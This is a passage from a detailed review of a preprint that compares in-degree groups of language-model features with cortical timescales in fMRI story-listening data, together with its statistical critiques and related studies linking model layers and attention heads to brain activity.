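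He and Toyoizumi found that prediction accuracy for layer 9 was highest in A4 and A5, two auditory areas in the upper temporal lobe. (These names come from the Glasser atlas, a widely used division of the cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere.) Accuracy was next highest in areas 44 and 45, which make up Broca's area in the frontal lobe, and in several areas along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove below the auditory cortex. It was also notable in other parts of the frontal lobe and in the parietal areas PF, PFm and PGi.

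### Where each group predicts better

The difference map is positive where the high in-degree group predicts the brain better and negative where the low in-degree group does. The low in-degree group did better in A4, A5, 44, 45 and STSdp, an area in the superior temporal sulcus. The high in-degree group did better in PF and PFt in the lower parietal lobe, in 7m on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and in 6r, a premotor area next to Broca's area. To check that the differences were larger than chance would produce, He and Toyoizumi shuffled the features along the text and recomputed the map. The shuffled differences had a standard deviation of 0.004, much smaller than typical values in the real map.

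Most of this agrees with the hierarchy that Lerner and colleagues found by scrambling a story. The auditory areas on the low side are close to the regions that responded reliably even to scrambled or backward speech. On the high side, 7m is part of the precuneus, and PF and PFt lie near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. These regions responded reliably only when paragraphs were intact.

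Broca's area is harder to interpret. He and Toyoizumi list areas 44 and 45 among the lower regions of the hierarchy, along with A4 and A5. But neuroscientists usually associate Broca's area with grammar and combining words, which require more integration than recognising sounds. A workspace account also doesn't obviously explain why areas 44 and 45 fall on the low side while the adjacent area 6r falls on the high side. The map may separate the core language areas and auditory cortex from the regions around them, rather than separating areas by how much they integrate.

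Differences in predictability could produce part of this pattern, because the areas on the low side are among those that layer 9 predicts best overall. Suppose the noise ceiling is 0.5 in one area and 0.2 in another, and in both areas the low in-degree group reaches 40% of the ceiling and the high in-degree group reaches 36%. The difference is then −0.02 in the first area and −0.008 in the second. The second area appears to favour the high in-degree group more, although the groups' relative performance is the same in both areas.

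This can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform advantage for one group would give every area the same sign, and the real map has both positive and negative differences. It could still change the order of the areas, which He and Toyoizumi go on to analyse. Dividing each difference by the area's noise ceiling would remove the effect, and the recordings contain the data needed to calculate that ceiling.

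### Measuring time constants

He and Toyoizumi calculated a time constant for each point of the cortex by fitting an exponential decay to the signal's correlation with its own past, at delays of up to 10 images or 15 seconds:

$$R(\Delta) \propto e^{-\Delta/\tau} .$$

The preprint omits the minus sign from the exponential. This is almost certainly a typing error, because without it the correlation would grow with the delay. The time constant $\tau$ is the delay at which the correlation has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. A signal with a time constant of 6 seconds is therefore still correlated with its earlier values several images later.

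He and Toyoizumi report small time constants in areas unrelated to language. Among language areas, the constants rise from the lower to the higher end of the hierarchy. Nastase asks why early auditory areas don't have visibly shorter time constants in this map, since they should be the fastest. Nastase also questions hiding values below 1.5 seconds, the time between two images. Constants that short are hard to measure with this scanner, but hiding them removes the areas that could best show the lower end of the hierarchy.

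Measurement noise may make some of the estimated time constants too short. If a signal has a true time constant of 6 seconds, and half of the recorded variance is noise that changes randomly from image to image, the correlation between neighbouring images, taken 1.5 seconds apart, is $0.5 \times e^{-1.5/6} \approx 0.39$. An exponential that starts at 1 and passes through this value has a time constant of only 1.6 seconds. An area could therefore appear fast because it responds weakly to the story. Letting the exponential's starting height vary, as Murray and colleagues did for single neurons, largely avoids this problem.

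He and Toyoizumi write that they used time constants because the scrambling experiment "cannot be reproduced in our case". Most of the Narratives stories are available only in their original order, but the collection includes two scrambled versions of a nine-minute story, "It's Not the Fall That Gets You", one cut into longer pieces and one into shorter pieces. Of the people who heard the original, 23 also heard the version with longer pieces and 24 heard the one with shorter pieces.

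Researchers could use these scans to measure which areas lose their shared response when the order changes. This would be a smaller test than Lerner and colleagues' because all the cuts fall between sentences, so it can't separate areas that respond to words from areas that need whole sentences. It would still measure integration in the brain more directly than a time constant does. As another option, Nastase mentions work by Vo, Jain and others, who found a similar hierarchy by manipulating the model's input instead of the story people hear.

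### Comparing the two maps

He and Toyoizumi then compared the difference map with the time-constant map area by area. They included only the 44 areas where the language model's average prediction accuracy exceeded 0.06, about a quarter of the atlas if each area counts once for both hemispheres. For each area, they averaged the time constants and the differences, and they call the average difference an information integration index.

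They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the areas. Each area gets one rank for its index and another for its time constant. If $d_a$ is the difference between the two ranks of area $a$, and no areas tie, the correlation for $n$ areas is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_a d_a^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

It is 1 if both measures give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

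The correlation was 0.54, with a reported p-value of 0.00014, calculated as if the areas were independent. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of this size means that the area with the longer time constant also has the higher index in about 69% of randomly chosen pairs.

Restricting the analysis to well-predicted areas makes this result more informative. Areas unrelated to language tend to have short time constants and differences close to zero, so including them would confuse which areas process language with how those areas are ordered. But the cutoff of 0.06 is a judgement, and repeating the comparison at 0.04 or 0.08 would show whether the correlation depends on a few areas near the cutoff.

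### Time constants inside the model

If integration and slowness go together in the brain, they might also go together in the language model. He and Toyoizumi tested this on the raw dimensions of layer 9, without PCA. They calculated a time constant for how quickly each dimension's activation changes, using delays of up to 50 tokens, and compared it with the dimension's in-degree. The rank correlation was 0.30, so dimensions with more incoming links tend to change more slowly, but the relationship is weak.

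The model's time constants are also far shorter than the brain's. They were below 2 tokens for 98% of the dimensions. At about five tokens per image, 2 tokens correspond to 0.6 seconds of speech, whereas time constants in the brain typically span several seconds. Averaging within each image makes the features only slightly smoother. If a feature has a time constant of 2 tokens, its averages in neighbouring images have a correlation of only about 0.25. The model and the brain may therefore share an ordering from fast to slow, but their timescales differ.

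The result also doesn't directly describe the groups in the main comparison, because those groups consist of principal components. A component can combine many dimensions so that their fast changes cancel and a slow signal remains. It would be more useful to report the time constant and in-degree of each of the 20 components, since any difference in speed between the two halves could affect how well they predict the slow blood signal.

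He and Toyoizumi tried sorting the language features by time constant instead of in-degree. They split the features into a fast and a slow group, fitted an encoding model to each, and subtracted the fast group's accuracy from the slow group's. The fast features predicted A4 and A5 better, while the slow ones predicted PF and 31pd better. Area 31pd is part of the posterior cingulate cortex, which belongs to the default mode network.

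They present this as a sanity check, because a slow feature should match a slow brain area if their account is right. But splitting features by timescale produces a similar hierarchy without a noise experiment, an influence matrix or a graph, so the main difference map may reflect how quickly features change instead of how many sources they combine.

### Other layers and models

He and Toyoizumi also calculated each brain area's index for their three other pairs of layers. They compared the resulting rankings of the areas with each other, with the main result and with the ranking based on the brain's time constants. The table gives all the rank correlations, with those not significant at the 0.05 level in parentheses.

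| | OPT-125m, layer 8 | OPT-125m, layer 9 | OPT-350m, layer 12 | GPT-2, layer 9 | Brain time constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m, layer 8 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| OPT-125m, layer 9 | 0.81 | 1.0 | (0.08) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| OPT-350m, layer 12 | 0.31 | (0.08) | 1.0 | 0.39 | (0.23) |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Brain time constants | 0.36 | 0.54 | (0.23) | 0.47 | 1.0 |

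GPT-2 provides the best support. A different company trained it on different text, yet its order correlates at 0.66 with the main result and at 0.47 with the time constants. The two layers of OPT-125m agree more closely, with a correlation of 0.81, but this is less surprising because most of layer 9's activations carry over from layer 8. Even so, moving both the source and the target down by one layer reduces the correlation with the time constants from 0.54 to 0.36.

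The larger OPT model doesn't reproduce the main result. Its order has a correlation of only 0.08 with that of OPT-125m and a nonsignificant correlation of 0.23 with the time constants. The pattern appears in two small models with 12 layers each but not in the one larger model tested, so these results justify a narrower claim than He and Toyoizumi's, which is that their method is robust across layers and models.

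The choice of layers may explain the failure. OPT-350m has 24 layers, so layers 6 and 12 are a quarter and half of the way through the model, while layers 4 and 9 in the main analysis are a third and three-quarters of the way through. Testing OPT-350m at the matching layers, 8 and 18, could show whether the result depends on depth or on the model. If this pair also failed, it would be hard to argue that the hierarchy is a general property of language models.

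### Maps from out-degree and from whole layers

The out-degree analyses gave correlations of a similar size. He and Toyoizumi subtracted the accuracy of layer 4's high out-degree group from that of layer 9's high in-degree group, and the resulting order correlated with the time constants at 0.57 (p = 0.00005). Within layer 4, subtracting the high out-degree group's accuracy from the low out-degree group's gave a correlation of 0.37 (p = 0.015).

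The larger value, 0.57, is less convincing than it looks because much of it may come from general differences between early and late layers. Comparing two layers can reveal a hierarchy without any graph. When He and Toyoizumi mapped layer 9's accuracy minus layer 1's, using all the features, the pattern was similar to both the in-degree map and the time-constant map.

Nastase doubts that we can learn much about the hierarchy even from comparing whole layers. Layer 9 simply predicts language processing better than layer 1, he argues, so the map mainly shows the language network. Another analysis by He and Toyoizumi partly answers this objection. They divided each area's accuracy at every layer by its accuracy at layer 9, which removes the overall differences in predictability between areas. Layer 1 predicted A4 and A5 almost as well as layer 9 did, while the higher layers improved predictions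 more in PF and 31pd. They could apply the same correction to the in-degree map.

The correlation within layer 4 is weaker, and He and Toyoizumi note that this layer doesn't yet predict higher areas well. If both groups predict an area with low accuracy, the difference between their accuracies is small, and noise can easily change its rank.

### Later versions and replications

The study doesn't appear to have a journal version. The *Publications* page on Zhengqi He's personal website lists it only as a 2023 preprint, with links to the code and a poster. No other group seems to have published a replication of the in-degree result.

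He and Toyoizumi took the reduction to 20 components from *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), a study of 304 people listening to short stories. Caucheteux and colleagues confirmed that language-model activations map linearly onto brain responses and examined predictions over several timescales. This supports using encoding models with such data, but they didn't test whether a feature's number of incoming links matters.

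A replication would be fairly easy, since the recordings, the language models and He and Toyoizumi's code are all public. It could first reproduce the correlation of 0.54, then rank the areas again after dividing each area's score by its noise ceiling, and finally repeat the analysis across all pairs of layers in larger models.

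## How strong the statistical evidence is

He and Toyoizumi compare their brain maps with maps from shuffled features and report a p-value for the match between the difference map and the brain's time constants. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance, so it depends on what the test assumes chance can produce. Samuel Nastase objects in the 2024 entry of his *Open reviews* that the shuffling probably makes chance results look too small, and that the p-values don't support conclusions about people in general.

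### Shuffling removes autocorrelation

The accuracies that He and Toyoizumi get from shuffled features form a null distribution, the range of values to expect if the features were unrelated to the brain. They don't specify in the preprint how they shuffle the features. If they shuffle the features of individual images, Nastase writes, this destroys the features' autocorrelation, the similarity between values close together in time.

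This matters because two slow signals can match by accident. If both happen to rise for half a minute, they agree over 20 images in a row, while shuffled features jump around too much to stay in step with a slow brain signal. For two unrelated signals with $n$ images, the variance of their correlation is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} R_x(k)\, R_y(k) ,$$

where $R_x(k)$ and $R_y(k)$ are the autocorrelations at a delay of $k$ images, and the sum includes negative delays. Shuffling one signal leaves only the term for $k = 0$, which equals 1. If both signals have a time constant of 6 seconds and the images are 1.5 seconds apart, the full sum is about 4.1, so chance correlations are twice as large as the shuffle suggests.

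A correction of this size wouldn't threaten the finding that layer 9 predicts brain activity. The shuffled accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.003, and even if that doubled to 0.006, the real average of 0.0429 would still be about seven times as large. The correction would matter more for the difference map. For example, a difference of 0.01 between the two groups would fall from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.25 if the reported standard deviation of 0.004 doubled.

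Nastase recommends three methods that largely preserve autocorrelation. A circular shift moves the whole series by, say, 100 images and wraps the end round to the beginning. Block permutation cuts the series into stretches and shuffles them, which disturbs the autocorrelation only where the stretches join. Phase randomization splits the series into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave and gives it a random starting point. The autocorrelation depends only on the strengths, so it stays the same. With 20 components, the analyst should shift each frequency by the same random amount in every component, because otherwise the correlations between components would disappear too.

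A circular shift can also reveal whether cross-validation mistakenly tested on images that lie between training images. He and Toyoizumi describe their procedure as "multi-fold leave-one-out cross-validation" but don't say whether each fold is a continuous stretch of images. If it isn't, circularly shifted features would still predict brain activity, because they give neighbouring images similar values. Shuffled features would not, so the reported null distribution can't rule out this mistake.

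Nastase also asks whether the researchers test each voxel separately, in which case they need to correct for the number of tests. In a map with 80,000 points and no real effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 4,000 false positives.

### Listeners, areas and dimensions

He and Toyoizumi average their maps over all listeners and then correlate the values of 44 brain areas, so the sample for their p-value of 0.00014 is the areas. As Nastase points out, that p-value doesn't support a conclusion about the population of listeners, and neither does a shuffling test within each listener.

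An analyst could instead calculate the correlation with the time constants separately for each person and test whether these correlations tend to be positive. Nastase suggests a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the correlations by absolute value and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. With 345 participants, this test would be powerful. But many of them heard the same stories, so an accidental match between one story and the features could recur in everyone who heard it. Repeating the analysis for each story would show whether the result depends on a few of the 27 stories.

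Nastase raises the same objection to the correlation of 0.30 between in-degree and time constant inside the model. He writes that its p-value treats the tokens as the sample, but the numbers fit the 768 raw dimensions. With 768 independent points,

$$t = 0.30 \sqrt{\frac{766}{1 - 0.30^2}} \approx 8.7 ,$$

which gives a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, close to the reported $10^{-17}$. With 43,000 points, roughly the number of words in the stories, the p-value would have more than 800 zeros after the decimal point. His advice to give these p-values less emphasis still makes sense, because the dimensions all belong to one layer of one trained network.

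### Neighbouring areas are not independent

Brain areas that are close together tend to have similar values, which is called spatial autocorrelation. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, this similarity typically extends over tens of millimetres. Some of it is biological, and some comes from the smoothing that researchers apply to brain images. For example, the auditory areas A4 and A5 are neighbours, so if A4 has a short time constant and favours the low in-degree group, A5 probably does too and adds little new evidence.

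The effect on a correlation is the same as with slow signals in time. If $r_x(a,b)$ and $r_y(a,b)$ measure how strongly areas $a$ and $b$ resemble each other in the two maps, the effective number of independent areas is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n^2}{\sum_{a,b} r_x(a,b)\, r_y(a,b)} .$$

Suppose the 44 areas form clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.8 between areas in the same cluster and none between clusters. Each area then contributes $1 + 3 \times 0.8^2 = 2.92$ to the sum, and the effective number is 44 / 2.92, or about 15. With clusters of about six, the effective number is between 10 and 11.

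For their in-degree groups, He and Toyoizumi report three significant correlations with the brain's time constants. The table shows how the p-values of these correlations change. The effective numbers of 15 and 10 are illustrative assumptions, since the preprint doesn't estimate the true number.

| In-degree groups from | Correlation | p with 44 areas | p with 15 areas | p with 10 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
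| OPT-125m, layer 9 | 0.54 | 0.00015 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| OPT-125m, layer 8 | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The main result's p-value stays below 0.05 as long as at least 14 areas are effectively independent. The two supporting results need more independent areas. The correlations don't change with this number, and they remain useful measures of how well the maps match. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* also distinguishes correlations from p-values, because an analyst can divide the same cortex into a few areas or thousands of points and get very different p-values.

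### Rotated and surrogate maps

Researchers usually deal with spatial autocorrelation by comparing the real correlation with correlations from artificial maps that are equally smooth. The spin test makes these maps by rotation. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* describes a version that projects the cortex onto a sphere, marks the centre of each area and rotates the centres at random. Each area then takes the value of the rotated area whose centre lands closest to its own. This moves the values to new locations while keeping most neighbouring values together. After 1,000 rotations, the p-value is the share of rotated maps that match the other map at least as well as the original did.

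Rotation requires projecting the folded cortex onto a sphere, which distorts distances. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the rotated maps therefore preserve autocorrelation imperfectly and produce too many false positives. Removing the most distorted rotations reduced the problem.

A different method, BrainSMASH, builds surrogate maps without rotating anything. It measures smoothness with a variogram, which shows how much areas differ depending on the distance $d$ between them:

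$$\gamma(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{average of } (x_a - x_b)^2 \text{ over pairs of areas at distance } d .$$

*Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* uses this method and describes its steps. The software shuffles the values of the real map, smooths them to make neighbouring values similar again, and rescales the result to match the original variogram. The researchers then replace the surrogate's values with the original values in the same rank order, so both maps contain the same numbers.

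BrainSMASH seems better than a rotation test for He and Toyoizumi's comparison, which covers only about a quarter of the cortex. A rotation would often bring in values from areas unrelated to language, which tend to have short time constants, so the rotated maps would differ from the real one in their values as well as their positions. BrainSMASH avoids this if it generates surrogate maps from the 44 areas alone, although these give only 946 pairs for estimating the variogram. Either test would be easy to run with the *neuromaps* toolbox, which includes nine such methods.

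These tests don't solve the population problem. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* shows mathematically that as the number of subjects grows, differences between individuals average out of the spin test, leaving only variation between locations. A spin test with 345 listeners could therefore show that the average maps match, but not how many listeners have the pattern.

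They also can't remove a cause that affects both maps. He and Toyoizumi calculate the time constants and the difference map from the same recordings, so an area with a weak signal may have both a short estimated time constant and a small difference. Taking the time constants from other people's recordings would remove chance errors that the two maps share, but an area whose signal is weak in everyone would still affect both maps.

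### Slow features and slow areas

He and Toyoizumi found a similar hierarchy when they split the features by speed instead of by in-degree. The encoding model's prediction is a weighted sum of features. A sum of fast features usually changes fast too, so it can't follow a slow brain signal well. Slow features would then better predict brain areas with slow signals, whether or not those features combine information from many sources.

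It is unclear how much this contributes to the main result. The correlation of 0.30 between in-degree and time constant means that the two rankings share about 9% of their variance. If the same relation held for the 20 principal components, and their values were roughly normally distributed, the high in-degree half would be slower than the low half by about half a standard deviation. This is a moderate difference, but the brain effects are also small.

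Overall accuracy could have a similar effect. The language model predicts the auditory areas best, and these should also have short time constants and favour the low in-degree group. An analyst can remove the contribution of a third variable $z$ with a partial correlation,

$$\rho_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{xz}^2)(1 - \rho_{yz}^2)}} .$$

If overall accuracy had a correlation of −0.6 with both the difference map and the time constants, controlling for accuracy would reduce the correlation between the map and the time constants from 0.54 to 0.28. The value of −0.6 is invented, but He and Toyoizumi have the data to calculate the real correlations.

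### How much simple features explain

A language model's brain score is how accurately it predicts brain activity, and other researchers have measured how much of that score simpler features can explain. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended that work. An earlier preprint of the 2026 paper had the more sweeping title "Illusions of alignment".

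The datasets contain fMRI from 10 people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brains of 5 people reading single sentences, and fMRI from 5 people listening to stories. Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly assigned individual samples to training and testing, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both.

Hadidi and colleagues showed the effect of this choice with a baseline that contains no linguistic information. It gives similar values to neighbouring moments within a passage and unrelated values to different passages. With random splits, the baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, or better. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline scored zero by design, while GPT-2 XL still scored significantly above zero.

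The splits also changed which layers seemed best. For the passages, early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with random splits, but intermediate layers scored highest when the researchers held out whole passages. The correlation between the two layer profiles ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. He and Toyoizumi's accuracy peaks at layer 9 of 12, which looks more like the result from held-out passages. This is mildly reassuring about their cross-validation, but it doesn't prove that the method is sound, because the models and recordings differ.

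Even with whole passages held out, simple features explained most of what the language model could predict. Hadidi and colleagues measured this with variance partitioning. They fitted regressions with the simple features, with the language model and with both, and calculated the share

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}} ,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the brain signal's variance that a regression predicts. If the simple features predict 2.8%, the language model 3.0% and both together 3.4%, the model adds 0.6 points. The simple features therefore account for 80% of its score.

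For the passages, position, word rate and static word vectors together accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's score. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels. For the single sentences, the position of each word alone accounted for over 80%. For the stories, the share was nearly 100%, but this means little because GPT-2 XL predicted almost nothing there. Feghhi and colleagues had already found that it performed at chance on that dataset.

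Static word vectors carry information about meaning, so their contribution isn't just an artefact. In the first passage experiment, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position accounted for 39% of GPT-2 XL's score. Adding static vectors raised this to 81%, and adding features for word senses and sentence structure raised it to 90%. Much of the score therefore depends on what the words mean, but little of it requires combining them in context. This is a problem for He and Toyoizumi's hypothesis, which is about integration.

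Untrained models give a clearer example of a confound. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of an untrained GPT-2 XL's brain score in every dataset. Some researchers had concluded from the high scores of untrained models that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a network with random weights can encode sentence length because its first MLP turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum over a sentence grows with every token. He and Toyoizumi largely prevent this by averaging tokens within each image, but their features can still encode position.

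Position can matter in longer stories too. Hadidi and colleagues cite a study by Antonello and others that found a positional signal in roughly the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded that part from testing. Those 100 seconds would be almost a quarter of the seven-minute "Pie Man" recording. A slow feature that tracks position could predict such a signal without representing anything about the plot.

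*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter controls to recordings from electrodes and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The language model's features had to beat both a baseline of simple features and the best of eight controls, including circular shifts, shuffled blocks and random features with the same autocorrelation. They beat the baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons but never passed the full test, and all 146 of the study's final comparisons failed.

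These results are weaker evidence against brain prediction than they first appear. The language model's raw correlation with the brain was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so there was little successful prediction for the controls to explain. Also, 378 of the comparisons came from a single MEG dataset. Jia limits the conclusion to the data and features tested.

### Replies to the critics

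In a 2025 entry of his *Open reviews*, Nastase agrees that random splits undermine central results of the 2021 study, but he worries that readers will apply the criticism to the whole field. He checked a selection of other papers and found that most had held out continuous stretches or whole stories for testing. He also considers the three datasets small and unusual. He argues that the critics would need to repeat their analysis on larger datasets, including Narratives, before claiming that the results fail in general.

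Hadidi and colleagues take much the same position in their published paper. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found random splits in only one, and they restrict their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed. They acknowledge that studies with more participants and longer stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. In their own reanalysis, this relationship disappeared among language models.

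Nastase adds that many fMRI studies since 2016 have included features such as word rate and the rate of speech sounds to account for simple effects. But He and Toyoizumi don't report including any such features, so this defence of the field doesn't cover their study.

Further evidence suggests that brain scores reflect something about language. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match between models and fMRI data remains after dimensionality reduction and occurs only for models trained on human language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling text well. These models showed lower linguistic competence, especially in tasks involving meaning and grammar.

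Neither study tests integration, though. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* finds that the models reliably predict brain activity in Mandarin, English and French, but suggests this may mainly reflect word meanings that the brain and the models share. Neither the models' surprisal for each word nor the compression of their activations followed the same pattern across layers as the brain scores.

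### Controls for the in-degree result

The simplest addition would be to include word rate, position and static word vectors in both of He and Toyoizumi's regressions. If $C$ stands for these features, $H$ for the high in-degree group and $L$ for the low one, the corrected difference map is

$$\left(R^2_{H+C} - R^2_C\right) - \left(R^2_{L+C} - R^2_C\right) = R^2_{H+C} - R^2_{L+C} .$$

Using $R^2$ instead of correlations also makes differences easier to compare between areas. An advantage of one percentage point in variance predicted is a correlation difference of about 0.016 if the two groups predict 10% and 9% (0.316 versus 0.300), but 0.041 if they predict 2% and 1% (0.141 versus 0.100). The simple features should have their own ridge penalty, as in Hadidi and colleagues, because a single penalty for all features can suppress a small set.

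An analyst could separate in-degree from speed by pairing components with similar time constants and putting the one with more incoming links in each pair in the high group. Scaling all components to the same variance would prevent the ridge penalty from favouring either group. Twenty components give only ten pairs, and some would match badly, so starting with 100 would be better.

The analyst could also fit the in-degree groups of an untrained OPT-125m to brain activity. If the high in-degree group still favoured slow areas, position or the architecture would be a more likely explanation than a learned way of integrating language.

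Random splits would test the in-degree grouping most directly. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 components as the "high" group, and a random sample of 1,000 would be enough. For each split, the analyst would make a difference map and correlate it with the time constants. Swapping the two groups reverses the sign, so the correlations from all possible splits centre on zero, but they could still vary widely. If the slowest few components determine most of the pattern, any split that puts them in the same group could reach a correlation of 0.54.

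This test also accounts for spatial autocorrelation, because every split uses the same 44 areas and the same recordings. The analyst could keep only the random splits whose halves differ in speed as much as the real groups do. If the real groups still matched the time constants better than almost all of these splits, speed alone would not explain the result.

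## Other feature groups compared with brain recordings

He and Toyoizumi group features by counting links, which makes it hard to say what the features in each group represent. Other researchers have compared brain recordings with whole layers, attention heads, single units and SAE features. Many of these groups are easier to interpret, and even without an influence matrix, several produce an order that resembles the cortical hierarchy.

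### Layers and the timing of brain responses

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used electrocorticography, which records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Unlike fMRI, it is fast enough to follow brain activity in the half second after a word. Nine patients who had these electrodes for epilepsy monitoring listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL and reduced the activations of each of its 48 layers to 50 principal components.

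For each layer and electrode, they fitted a separate regression every 25 milliseconds, from 2 seconds before a word began to 2 seconds after. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the average prediction accuracy of layer $\ell$ at time $t$ in one brain region, the layer fits that region best at

$$t^*_\ell = \arg\max_t \; r_\ell(t) .$$

They then correlated these best times with the layer numbers. A positive correlation means that deeper layers match later brain activity.

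For words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. It was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 at the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. The middle of the superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex, showed no clear order. The best times varied most at the temporal pole, where the first layer fitted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after.

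The tiny p-values exaggerate the strength of this evidence. Goldstein and colleagues tested the correlations by shuffling the layer numbers, which treats the 48 layers as independent observations. But because of the residual stream, layer 21 contains nearly the same activations as layer 20, so its best time will usually be similar. The researchers also found a significant effect of layer order in a second, more convincing analysis, which allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients.

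An orderly sequence could also arise if the first layer fits one moment best, the last layer fits another, and the layers between them simply blend the two. To test this, the researchers made 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by interpolating between the first and last. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations than the artificial ones. Hand-made features for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning showed no significant order, but with only four levels, even a strong order would be hard to detect.

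In the in-degree map, Broca's area (areas 44 and 45) fell on the same side as the auditory areas A4 and A5. In the electrode data, it is more like the higher regions because it has the ordered sequence that the region near auditory cortex lacks. Areas 44 and 45 also had almost the same average best time, at 155 and 152 milliseconds.

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this order depends on the model. They compared 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. They reversed the usual regression by predicting each model's activations from all the MEG sensors together, so their results show when the brain's activity matches a layer, but not where in the cortex.

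The correlation between layer depth and the time of the best match to the brain recordings was computed over nine layers of each model. Averaged over nine models, it was 0.99. GPT-2 XL had the lowest value of the nine, at 0.85. Deeper layers also matched later in two models that aren't standard transformers, but not in untrained models.

The correlation rose with both model size and context length. In Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, it rose from 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 when the model was given each word alone to 0.93 when it was given 1,000 words, with most of the gain in the first 50. Each correlation is imprecise, however, because it comes from only nine layers. Even if the layers were independent, a value of 0.44 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.85.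 The steady rise across the eight Pythia models is better evidence than the value for any one of them.

Two models that read text in both directions, BERT and RoBERTa, predicted brain activity about as accurately as the others but had much lower correlations between depth and time. A model can therefore predict brain activity well without processing information in the same order as the brain. This supports He and Toyoizumi's decision to look for more than accuracy. But the trend with size contrasts with their results, in which the in-degree pattern appeared in OPT-125m but not in the larger OPT-350m.

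### Attention heads and how far they look back

A layer's activations contain everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the output of each attention head before it is added to the stream. This output contains only what the head collects at that layer, so it largely avoids the copying that complicates He and Toyoizumi's matrix.

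The main model in the study by Kumar and colleagues was BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They compared its 144 heads with fMRI from 63 people in the Narratives collection, who had each heard one or two of three stories. They included word rate, the rate of speech sounds and periods of silence in the regressions, but left them out when measuring accuracy. Samuel Nastase, the study's senior author, also reviewed He and Toyoizumi's preprint.

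The heads' combined outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the full activations did, and both outperformed labels for grammar in most language regions. Accuracy varied more from layer to layer for the heads' outputs than for the full activations. The best layer, averaged across language areas, was 7.2 for the heads' outputs and 8.9 for the full activations.

To compare brain areas, the researchers measured how much weight the regression gave each head when predicting activity in each of 192 small areas of the cortex. They then used PCA to summarise the 144 weights per area, and two components accounted for 92% of the variance. The second component correlated at 0.65 with a head's look-back distance, the average number of tokens back that it attends. In prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas, the regression gave more weight to heads that look further back.

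Picking the strongest correlation among several components could produce a high value by chance, so the researchers repeated the search after shuffling the features between heads in the same layer. The strongest correlation was then only 0.26. The original result also appeared in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.77.

Look-back distance is easy to interpret and closely resembles the temporal receptive window. It is arguably a better measure of integration over time than in-degree, which counts source components without recording how far back their influence extends. However, attention weights show which tokens a head draws on but not how much the information changes later features. A head may attend strongly to a distant token and add almost nothing to the stream. The output of a head that averages over many earlier tokens also tends to change slowly. The better fit of look-back distance to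 prefrontal areas could therefore come from this slow change alone, the same confound that affects the in-degree groups.

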